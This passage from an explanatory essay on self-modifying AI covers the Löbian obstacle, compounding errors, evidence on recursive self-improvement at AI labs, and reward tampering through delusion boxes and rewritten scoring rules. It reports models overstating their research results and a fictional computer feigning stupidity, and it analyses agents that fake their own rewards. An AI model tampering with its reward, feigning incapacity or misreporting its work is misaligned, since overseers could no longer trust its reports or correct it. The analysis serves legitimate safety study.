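3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will serve the goal.

The agent can confirm the first step by reading the successor's code. But if T is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic, T cannot prove the second step, even though the agent already relies on T for its own decisions.

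The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. He showed that, for any statement φ, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T can also prove φ itself. If T could prove this conditional for every statement, including "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1 and be useless as a guide to the truth.

The proof uses a method of Gödel's to construct a self-referential sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ".

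1. Suppose that T proves S. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves S. Together, these two results give a proof of φ. T can follow this reasoning, so it establishes that if T proves S, then T proves φ.
2. We assumed that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Combining this with the first step, T establishes that if T proves S, then φ is true.
3. That conclusion is S, so T has now proved S.
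4. T can check that it has proved S. By S, φ follows, so T has proved φ.

In the factory, φ might be "closing the second production line on Tuesday serves the goal". The agent can prove that it should believe the successor's proof of φ only if it can prove φ itself. It could therefore approve the successor only for actions it had already worked out, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer successor. A Gödel machine can have the same problem if it tries to install a faster proof searcher and leave later decisions to it.

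The Löbian obstacle doesn't show that the successor would do anything wrong. T may be entirely reliable, but an agent that insists on proving this using only T will never succeed.

### Ways around the obstacle

One solution is to give the successor a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be T with an extra axiom stating that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can trust a successor that uses T. But T₁ cannot prove that whatever T₁ proves is true, so the successor has to use the weaker system. Adding such an axiom a hundred times would allow a hundred generations of successors, each able to prove a little less than the one before.

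The researcher Benja Fallenstein proposed a method called parametric polymorphism, which lets every generation keep the same axioms. The axioms mention a number κ without giving its value. The agent proves that its plan is safe for κ steps, and accepts its successor's proofs of safety for κ − 1 steps. Each generation is still trusted for one step fewer than the last, but both agents can use the same system because κ has no stated value. However, the agent must express its goal in terms of a limited number of steps. This requirement suits a goal such as avoiding disaster better than one with no end date.

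The agent could also require only a proof that the successor will act solely on proofs in T, rather than a proof that the successor's actions will serve the goal. It can get this proof by inspecting the successor's code, and it then assumes that T is reliable, as it does for its own actions. But it would have to reject any successor with a better proof system, so its descendants could never improve their logic.

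Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle entirely. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this and sketches results about agents that maximise expected utility. Under the paper's definition, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

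Some agents fail this test even when proofs pose no difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that considers only its present situation will refuse to pay after heads, because paying would then only lose it $10. Before the toss, however, being willing to pay is worth $45 on average, so the same agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays. An agent that uses *updateless decision theory* takes whichever action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays and has no need to rewrite itself.

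Demski and colleagues proved that an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, given several assumptions. The agent must not get worse outcomes merely because of how it thinks, and each modification may change only one of its responses. Its best choices in different situations must also fit together without special coordination. The agent must know its own decision rule, and it must not underestimate how well its future choices will turn out. Demski and colleagues compare this last requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

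*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers an agent that underestimates its future choices. The error carries over without growing, so a modification can look better than leaving the agent alone by at most the size of the error. The agent would end up trusting itself only if the error shrank towards zero as it learned.

These theorems concern an agent that is content to stay as it is. They don't provide a way to check a successor that thinks better, and they mostly leave out limits on computing power, which are a main reason to want such a successor. Demski and colleagues say that a realistic theorem would have to account for those limits directly.

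### What small mistakes do over time

Real agents also make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents that, at each step, choose an action and the policy they will follow at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agents discount the future by a factor γ, so an agent's total discounted utility from any point onwards is at most 1/(1 − γ).

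Their main case is an agent that knows its goal and its environment perfectly but doesn't always choose the best option. It starts out at most ε short of the best possible expected total. By step t, its expected loss from then on can be as large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

Discounting makes the first term grow exponentially until it reaches the second, at which point the agent achieves nothing. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε at the start may tolerate a far bigger one later.

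Suppose the factory agent takes one step a day, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The most it can earn from any day onwards is 10, so it begins within 1 percent of perfection. In the worst case, its losses grow like this:

| Day | Expected loss from that day onwards | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 11 | 0.29 | 3% |
| 21 | 0.82 | 8% |
| 31 | 2.4 | 24% |
| 41 | 6.8 | 68% |
| 45 | 10 | 100% |

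An agent could come close to this by working perfectly for 44 days and then installing a policy of doing nothing forever. On day 1, losing everything from day 45 onwards counts as only about 0.097, which is within its tolerance, but on day 45 the loss is total. If the agent could not modify itself and stayed within 0.1 of the best at every step, it would never lose more than 0.1. A more patient agent decays more slowly. With γ = 0.99 and the same 1 percent error at the start, a total loss takes about 460 days.

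Imperfect knowledge, by contrast, causes a limited loss that doesn't grow over time. Suppose the agent always chooses the option it judges best, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. Tětek and colleagues showed that it can lose up to 2 × 0.01/(1 − γ), where γ is its discount factor. This limit is 0.2 when γ = 0.9, and it is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. Errors in the agent's beliefs or discount factor also cause a limited loss. Such an agent rejects any modification that looks worse by its slightly mistaken standards, so it keeps its mistakes without adding to them. This helps if the designers got the goal nearly right, but the agent will also keep a goal that is badly wrong.

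With ε = 0, the formula gives a loss of zero, which agrees with Everitt and colleagues' earlier result that being able to modify itself doesn't harm a perfectly rational agent. Any ε above zero allows the agent to eventually fail completely. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would decline this way. They also assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time without giving anything up, and that nobody corrects it. Judged from the start with its own discounting, even the worst agent loses only ε. The later decline matters to people who care about the distant future and gave the agent a discount factor only to make its calculations manageable.

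### Whether any safeguard can last

Some people expect every mechanism for preserving goals to fail eventually. If each round of self-improvement carries a 1 percent risk of losing the goal, the goal has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 rounds and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500. An agent that expected to modify itself a billion times would need to keep the risk in each round well below one in a billion. Ordinary testing can't establish a risk that low, which is one reason to keep looking for proofs despite the Löbian obstacle.

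Failure is inevitable only if the risk per round doesn't fall fast enough. If it starts at 1 percent and halves every round, the total risk stays below 2 percent even over infinitely many rounds. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a similar hope, a "basin of instruction following" in which partly obedient AIs build more obedient ones. For this to work, each generation's ability to check the next must grow faster than the difficulty of checking it. Competition makes that less likely, because thorough checks take time that a careless rival can spend on the next upgrade.

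An agent may also not benefit from endless rounds of self-improvement. If each upgrade carries a 1 percent risk of changing its goal, the 100-day factory agent does best to stop after seven upgrades, with about a 93 percent chance of keeping its original goal.

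## Could each improvement bring the next one faster?

The factory agent's sums were based on every upgrade taking ten days and raising output by half, however many came before. In practice, a better planner designs its successor more quickly, but it also has to search harder because earlier planners have already found the easy improvements. However strongly the agent wants to improve, its self-improvement can run away only if the gain in speed outweighs the added difficulty, so that each round takes less time than the last.

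### The condition for a runaway

Suppose the first doubling of capability takes a year, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. The first n doublings then take

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ years

If r is less than 1, this total never exceeds 1/(1 − r), however large n becomes. With r = 0.8 the limit is five years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. With r = 1.25 each doubling takes longer than the last, and the total grows without limit.

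| Doublings | Capability compared with the start | Years if r = 0.8 | Years if r = 1 | Years if r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.4 | 5 | 8.2 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 4.5 | 10 | 33 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 4.9 | 20 | 343 |

With r = 1.25 growth slows for ever but never stops. Capability rises roughly as the cube of the time elapsed.

Capability would not literally become infinite in year five. With r = 0.8, the twentieth doubling takes about five days and the thirtieth about 14 hours, and no company could train a large model that quickly if training still took weeks. Something would eventually push r above 1, so the practical question is how much capability grows before then. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports on a white paper co-written by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief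 scientist, among others. In one of its scenarios, a year's worth of advances happens in weeks. In the r = 0.8 example, after about 4.7 years, capability has grown about four-thousandfold and each further doubling takes less than four weeks.

### What sets the factor

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the central issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more a system improves when it uses its improved thinking to work on itself. He looked for evidence in human evolution, the history of computer chips and the progress of chess programs. He also proposed that each side of the debate write down the curve it believes these returns follow, so that the historical record could rule some out.

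In a very simple version of such a curve, r = m/s, where m is the amount of research work each doubling of capability takes relative to the one before, and s is how many times faster the work goes after each doubling. If AI does all the research, and doubling its capability doubles its speed, s is 2. If each doubling also takes 60 percent more work than the last, m is 1.6 and r is 0.8. If each instead takes two and a half times as much work as the last, m is 2.5 and r is 1.25.

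Economists describe a rising m by saying that ideas get harder to find. Several things can also keep s below 2, and the most important is probably experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power (compute), and faster thinking doesn't supply more of it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, the organisation that assessed Anthropic's progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a standard economic formula in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that the pace of discovery is proportional to

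√(labour × compute)

Doubling the labour alone then makes discovery only 1.41 times as fast. With m = 1.6, r rises from 0.8 to 1.13, so the runaway becomes a slowdown. A company could restore the runaway by also doubling its compute at every step, but these doublings would have to come at ever shorter intervals, and chip factories take years to build. The formula also ignores the possibility that better researchers might get more out of each experiment.

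Steps that only people can do have a similar effect. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can do all of it except ten days of human decisions. If the AI works ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 days, more than half of them spent on human decisions. If it works a hundred times as fast, the project takes about 11 days, and no further speedup can bring it below ten. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) makes the same point about the company's own work, predicting that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

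### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The estimate that Anthropic made two years' progress in one comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

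Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. That may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The unreleased models also matter a good deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but argues that the unreleased ones rule this out.

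METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. Readers can't check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR also concluded that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

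We can't work out r from these figures. If capability used to double every twelve months but now doubles every six and continues at that pace, r is 1 from here on and there is no runaway. A single change of pace may be a one-time step rather than a trend, and a step can have causes unrelated to feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April by the research group that created the index, fitted several curves to past results and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. One was a hyperbola, the curve that a constant r below 1 produces. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but the main cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Such an invention can raise the pace once without making the next invention come sooner.

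Counts of code are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If code and everything else mattered equally, as labour and compute do in Cotra's formula, eight times as much code alone would give about 2.8 times as much research. Kwa tried several models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

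OpenAI has measured something closer to research itself: how often its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. In its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without any help, up from 23 percent in March. If the agents were no use on the remaining tasks and checking their work took no time, researchers would get through this work 1.9 times as fast at October's rate and 1.3 times as fast at March's. But researchers choose what to hand over, so the figure is weak evidence about the work they keep.

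Performance also varies widely around the average. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI's September report found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but OpenAI noted that its compute had also grown a great deal, so agents weren't the only cause.

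Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI's contribution may have grown in those weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the phrase loosely. The October index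 is better evidence than his remark, but it doesn't cover what happened afterwards.

### Engineering and invention

Agents that write code and watch training runs could make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. To improve itself without human researchers, AI would also have to come up with the ideas. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested this by asking two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether models can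 invent such methods.

An experiment that Salvaggio describes also suggests this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions from unpublished papers written by people, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering, but they were bad at deciding what evidence would settle a question and at recognising when an approach had failed and they should start again. Salvaggio thinks this is because companies train models largely on problems whose answers a computer can check. Such training improves coding and mathematics a lot, but it needn't improve the judgement that research requires. He also worries that copies of one model will tend to converge on the same ideas, whereas a self-improving system needs variety.

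Both tests used mid-2026 models, and a result like 15 percent can be out of date within months. Still, the tests help explain how Anthropic's benchmark scores could rise twice as fast while METR found that AI couldn't do the most important parts of training by itself. AI seems to have removed much of the labour around the ideas.

### The case for an explosion and the case against

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

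1. A model's capability depends on how much compute went into training it and on how efficiently the training used that compute. Researchers improve the efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to supply all the extra progress. Where compute used to account for between a third and a half of progress, efficiency must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.
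2. Researchers are only one of the two inputs to these discoveries, and experiment compute is the other. Since the pace depends on the square root of labour, doubling or tripling it takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at perhaps ten times.

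Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them work about twelve times as fast, which is close to her figure. She compares the speed-up to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. She expects it to grow as the models improve, and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The same figures also give reason for doubt. On Cotra's assumptions, a tenfold increase in labour has doubled the pace of progress. Doubling it again would take about five times as much labour as now, or fifty times the original amount, and more once we account for ideas becoming even harder to find. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether the next generation of models can supply that fivefold increase, and whether the generation after that can supply a similar one.

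The technologist Ramez Naam thinks this is unlikely. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. As an illustration of the loop at its current strength, if people make an improvement worth 1 unit, it helps AI to find a further 0.1 to 0.2 units, which helps it to find a tenth to a fifth of that, and so on, for a total of between 1.11 and 1.25 units. The loop makes progress faster, but it soon dies away when people stop making improvements themselves.

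Naam argues that each further step of AI progress has taken exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to keep up the present pace. He also thinks real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest, so impressive scores turn into modest gains. OpenAI's figures partly fit this picture. Its median researcher was using a little over $600 worth of AI a day at list prices in mid-August, and $2,400 by the November update. Naam does expect AI to advance incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

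He published his essay at the end of September, when he could still say that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment came out less than six weeks later and weakens that part of his case, at least for one company. But it doesn't undermine his main argument, because Cotra also assumes that ideas get harder to find and that AI must keep improving to compensate. He and Cotra disagree about whether AI's help will grow faster than the difficulty does. If Anthropic's training compute grows no faster than before over the next year or so and its progress speeds up again, that would be good evidence that r is below 1. If progress stays at twice the old rate, AI is only just keeping up with the difficulty.

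The case for an explosion may not depend on r being below 1. The white paper that Olson describes estimates that, once AI reaches the level of expert researchers, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of them. Suppose a company with a thousand researchers suddenly had the equivalent of a million, but no more compute. By Cotra's formula, discoveries would come about 32 times as fast. If progress depended on these discoveries alone, a doubling of capability that used to take a year would take about eleven and a half days. Even if every later doubling took 1.25 times as long as the one before, the first ten would take about a year and increase capability about a thousandfold.

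Naam's conclusion is therefore compatible with a very large burst of progress if full automation arrives suddenly. The burst would be much smaller if automation came gradually, because researchers would already have found many of the easy ideas by the time the last human step was automated. According to the white paper, an explosion is far from certain, and limited compute, difficulty in automating research, diminishing returns and slow training runs are among the things that could prevent it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the probability of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more, a view he called reluctant in *Automating AI Research* (2026). OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but one that works under human supervision.

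### When a company orders the improvement

In all of these measurements, the company wants the improvement. According to OpenAI's September report, people at the company set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The calculation of r doesn't depend on who wants the improvement, so this kind of loop could run away even if no agent in it wants to improve itself.

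The impatient factory agent shows that an agent can have reason to upgrade itself even if it cares little about the long term. With a discount factor of 0.9, it will never upgrade on its own, because an upgrade cuts the value of its future from 10 clips to about 5. But suppose the owner gives it a bonus for each finished upgrade, which arrives on the tenth day and is worth 13 clips to the agent. Discounted to the start, the bonus is worth about 5 clips, just enough to make upgrading the better choice. The agent still cares almost nothing about what the factory will make next month, but the bonus makes it act as if it shared the owner's concern for later production.

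A short horizon, a modest goal and the distrust of successors that Salib describes are therefore weaker safeguards than they look when one considers only the agent. An agent that distrusts successors can still write a successor's code as today's task and leave the company to decide whether to trust the result.

The people in charge can stop the loop, but they may be reluctant to. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that while METR was working in Anthropic's offices, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expressed a similar hope on the same weekend that his company described how AI was accelerating its research. A company that slows down alone loses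 ground to its rivals, as a cautious agent does when it competes with careless ones.

Companies can at least decide in advance what would make them take further precautions. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's figures show that Anthropic already has. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, the company's warning came late even though people were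 in charge and had a written rule.

Restricting one part of the loop may also just move the work elsewhere. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and confined it to more secure systems. Over the following week, the affected research used 59 percent less computing power on Astra-class models, but about 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models.

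The agents' motivators become more important as people withdraw. Removing the human steps could speed up the loop a great deal, but those steps include choosing the experiments and judging the results. In Epoch AI's test, people could see that the models had overstated their findings by comparing those findings with the human method. A company whose agents were inventing new methods would have no such comparison.

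## Will the agent subvert its own motivator?

An agent that can alter the mechanism that computes its score can make the score high whatever it does. Unlike a model that overstates its results, it doesn't have to fool anyone. Many people expect a capable agent to tamper with its score this way.

### A joke, a column and an argument

Joscha Bach gave his version in a 2018 tweet, writing that a superintelligent AI won't "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. The idea appeared earlier in Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in a passage that *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* reproduces. In it, a clever machine first works out whether it is easier to do a task or to get out of it. One type of computer in the novel pretends to be stupid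 so that people will leave it alone.

An agent avoids the "harder" option only if effort lowers its score. The factory agent avoids idle days because it could have spent them producing clips, and it has no preference between work and rest for their own sake. Bach's comparison therefore holds only for an agent that counts a faked score and an earned one as the same success.

In MIT Technology Review, Ed Boyden worried that motivation may fade as intelligence grows, even without tampering. He suggested that a very intelligent mind may dwell on the thought that nothing lasts, or imagine so many courses of action that it cannot settle on one. Both happen to people, but it is less clear that they would happen to an agent with a fixed motivator. An agent that discounts future clips gives practically no weight to the death of the sun, so learning about it changes none of its choices. Too many options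 can slow any planner down, but one that loses clips by delaying has a reason to cut its search short. Boyden also suggested that something may imitate the satisfaction of a goal, which is harder to dismiss.

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, tried to turn this suggestion into a general argument. A human-designed AI has a scoring rule, and either the rule or the means of consulting it must be part of the AI's own program. People may protect the rule, but a superintelligence can by definition get around the protections in ways no human designer would think of, perhaps by persuading someone to make the change. Once it can rewrite the rule, it will make the rule give everything the highest possible score, and it will then become inert because it has nothing left to gain. Menezes exempted systems that evolve under pressure to survive, because any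 that became inert would die out.

His example is a sliding-block puzzle, a grid of nine cells with eight numbered tiles and one gap. After n moves, the program scores 100 − n if the tiles are in order and −n if they are not. The shortest solution from his starting position takes two moves, so solving the puzzle scores at most 98. Menezes then also lets the program replace the scoring rule with one that returns infinity for every arrangement of the tiles. No solution can score higher, so the program replaces the rule and leaves the tiles as they are. He concludes that replacing the rule is "always" the optimal move.

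A new rule that returned 99 instead of infinity would also beat 98, so the program's choice depends on which rule it uses to score the states it predicts. When it looks ahead, it predicts a state in which the tiles are still jumbled and its memory holds a new rule. If it scores that state with the new rule, the result is infinity. If it uses its current rule, the result is −1, because the tiles are out of order and one step has gone by. In that case 98 is the better score, and the program solves the puzzle.

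Menezes's search tree uses the first method, but he gives no reason why every program would. His point about protection shows that a superintelligence could rewrite its rule, but not why it would want to. Good similarly showed that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, without giving it a motive to do so.

### Which agents use a delusion box

An agent can tamper with its inputs without changing its scoring rule. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) introduced the delusion box to study this. The paper divides the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, where the real events happen, and a box that every observation passes through before reaching the agent. At each step, the agent sends an action to the inner environment and a small program to the box. The program can turn any observation into any other, but initially it leaves them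 all unchanged.

Ring and Orseau considered four agents with unlimited computing power, which differ in what they score and how far ahead they look:

| Agent | What it scores | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-driven | The reward in each observation, from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes |
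| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible worlds its observations rule out | Not consistently |

The reward-driven agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. The agent may not be sure that it has the box, so Ring and Orseau worked out how sure it must be before it would choose to use it. Let p be the probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward the agent expects without using the box if the box exists.

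1. If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it gets 1 at every step. If there is no box, assume the worst, which is a reward of 0. Trying the box is therefore worth at least p on average.
2. If the agent works honestly and the box exists, it gets r. If there is no box, assume the best, which is a reward of 1. Honest work is therefore worth at most p × r + (1 − p).
3. The box is certainly the better choice once p is greater than p × r + 1 − p. Rearranged, this gives p > 1/(2 − r).

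An agent that averages 0.5 by honest work will use the box by the time it is 67 percent sure that the box exists. For an agent that averages 0.9, the threshold is 91 percent. The threshold, 1/(2 − r), rises with the honest average r but stays below 1 as long as r does.

These figures are upper limits, since both assumptions favour honest work. Suppose instead that honest work earns r whether or not there is a box, and that a failed attempt still earns nothing, perhaps because somebody notices and switches the agent off. The agent then tries the box once p is greater than r, so an agent that averages 0.5 needs to be only slightly more than 50 percent sure. If the agent loses nothing by failing, any p above zero is enough. Punishing failed attempts therefore delays the agent somewhat, especially if it is already doing well, but it can use that time to check its facts.

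Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, proved a simpler result for an agent that has no doubts. They assume that some action always yields the maximum reward of 1, that the agent can take it in any situation, and that no honest action yields more than some lower figure on average. Tampering now is then better than working honestly now by at least the difference between the two rewards, for every discount factor γ below 1. Suppose honest work yields 0.8 a day and γ is 0.9. Tampering every day is worth 10, while working honestly today and tampering from tomorrow is worth 0.8 + 9, or 9.8. With γ = 0.99 the totals are 100 and 99.8, so the difference is still 0.2. The factory agent's decision to upgrade depended heavily on its patience, because an upgrade reduces reward now and increases it later. Tampering of this kind increases reward immediately,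 so an impatient agent has as much reason to do it as a patient one.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent can be even quicker to use the box. Its score halves with each step it takes to reach the goal. If the box can produce the right observations in s steps and doing the actual work would take h steps, the agent uses the box by the time p exceeds 2 to the power s − h. Suppose the goal is to see a report that the thousandth clip is finished, and the box can show that report after three steps, while the factory needs thirteen steps to produce a real one. The agent then uses the box by the time p exceeds about one in a thousand.

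The prediction-seeking agent makes its observations easy to predict by having the box show it the same thing forever. Like the goal-seeking agent, it then can't see the outside world. The reward-driven agent can alter its reward alone and still receive everything else, which is why Ring and Orseau thought it a poor match for the human drug user it seems to resemble.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the delusion box, because it learns nothing from observations it programs itself. Suppose it knows it is in one of eight equally likely factories, all of which contain a box. If it uses its real sensors, each yes-or-no reading can rule out half of the remaining factories, so three readings can identify the right one. If it programs the box to show a red light, it would see a red light in any of the eight factories, so it can't rule any of them out.

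Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best design for a general AI, but this goes well beyond their result. The agent behaves as its motivator describes, but few people would want a paperclip factory run by an agent that only seeks knowledge. Their agent also assumes that the world follows a definite program, so everything it sees can teach it something. Real learners that seek novelty can get stuck on noise. In one experiment, Burda and colleagues gave a curious agent a "noisy TV" whose channel it could change. The TV drastically slowed the agent's learning, although the agent sometimes still learned to do the task.

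The result is limited because the other three agents all score their own observations. Even the goal-seeking agent counts its goal as reached when the right observations arrive, so these agents lose nothing when their observations stop matching the world. Requiring proof does not prevent this, since Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would also use the box. Such a machine demands proof that a change will raise its score, but that proof is easy to find if the machine can write the score itself.

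### Which rule judges the rewrite

The other way to subvert a motivator is to change the scoring rule, as in Menezes's puzzle. Everitt and colleagues modelled this with an agent that chooses, at each step, both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. They asked what the agent would choose under three ways of valuing the future.

Two of these belong to the future-utility (hedonistic) agent and the current-utility (realistic) agent. The third belongs to an *ignorant* agent, which judges the future by its present utility function, as the current-utility agent does, but predicts the future as though it will always follow its present policy. Designers are likely to build an ignorant agent if they treat the agent as something outside its world that its own actions can't affect.

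The chess program with the faulty text interface makes the differences concrete. Suppose that it expects to average 0.5 points a move by playing properly and that γ is 0.9, so honest play is worth 5 from the next move onwards. It discovers the command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. If it used the command, its later self would have no reason to play well and would average, say, 0.1. The three agents value the command as follows:

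| Agent | Leave the rule alone | Use the command |
|---|---|---|
| Future-utility (hedonistic) | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Current-utility (realistic) | 5 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues proved that each row holds in general. For the future-utility agent, which is the one in Menezes's puzzle, no plan can beat installing a rule that always returns 1, because the resulting total, 1/(1 − γ), is the highest possible.

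The ignorant agent gives the same value to every self-modification, harmful or not, because it expects to keep playing good chess whether or not it uses the command. It has no motive to subvert itself, but it could do so by accident, without predicting the harm.

The result for the current-utility agent takes a little more work.

1. The agent starts with the policy that is best by its original rule, given what its later selves will really do.
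2. It considers installing a new policy. Suppose that, after some observation that could come up, the new policy would choose a worse action by the original rule.
3. The agent gives every possible observation some probability. Installing the new policy would therefore lower its expected score, and it rejects the change, because it could keep the old policy instead.
4. Any policy that it does install must choose as well as the old one by the original rule. The same reasoning then applies to the next change, and to every one after that.

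A current-utility agent can still rewrite itself to run faster, as long as the faster version chooses equally well. Hibbard had earlier shown only that such an agent has at least one best policy that leaves itself alone. Designers need a stronger guarantee, because the ignorant agent also has such a policy but no reason to prefer it. Everitt and colleagues provided that guarantee by showing that *every* best policy of a current-utility agent avoids harmful changes.

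The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each change would do to it and always chooses the best option. A real agent may not meet these assumptions. Tětek and colleagues show how badly things can go if the agent makes small mistakes in choosing.

A more important limit, which Everitt and colleagues admit, is that the theorem doesn't cover the rule's inputs. The chess program's original rule returns the last reward the program received. If the program alters the chessboard software to report a win after every move, it gets a reward of 1 each time, which is worth 10 by its current rule. A current-utility agent would therefore refuse the command that rewrites its rule but would still corrupt the software that supplies the rule's inputs.

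### A game that separates the agents

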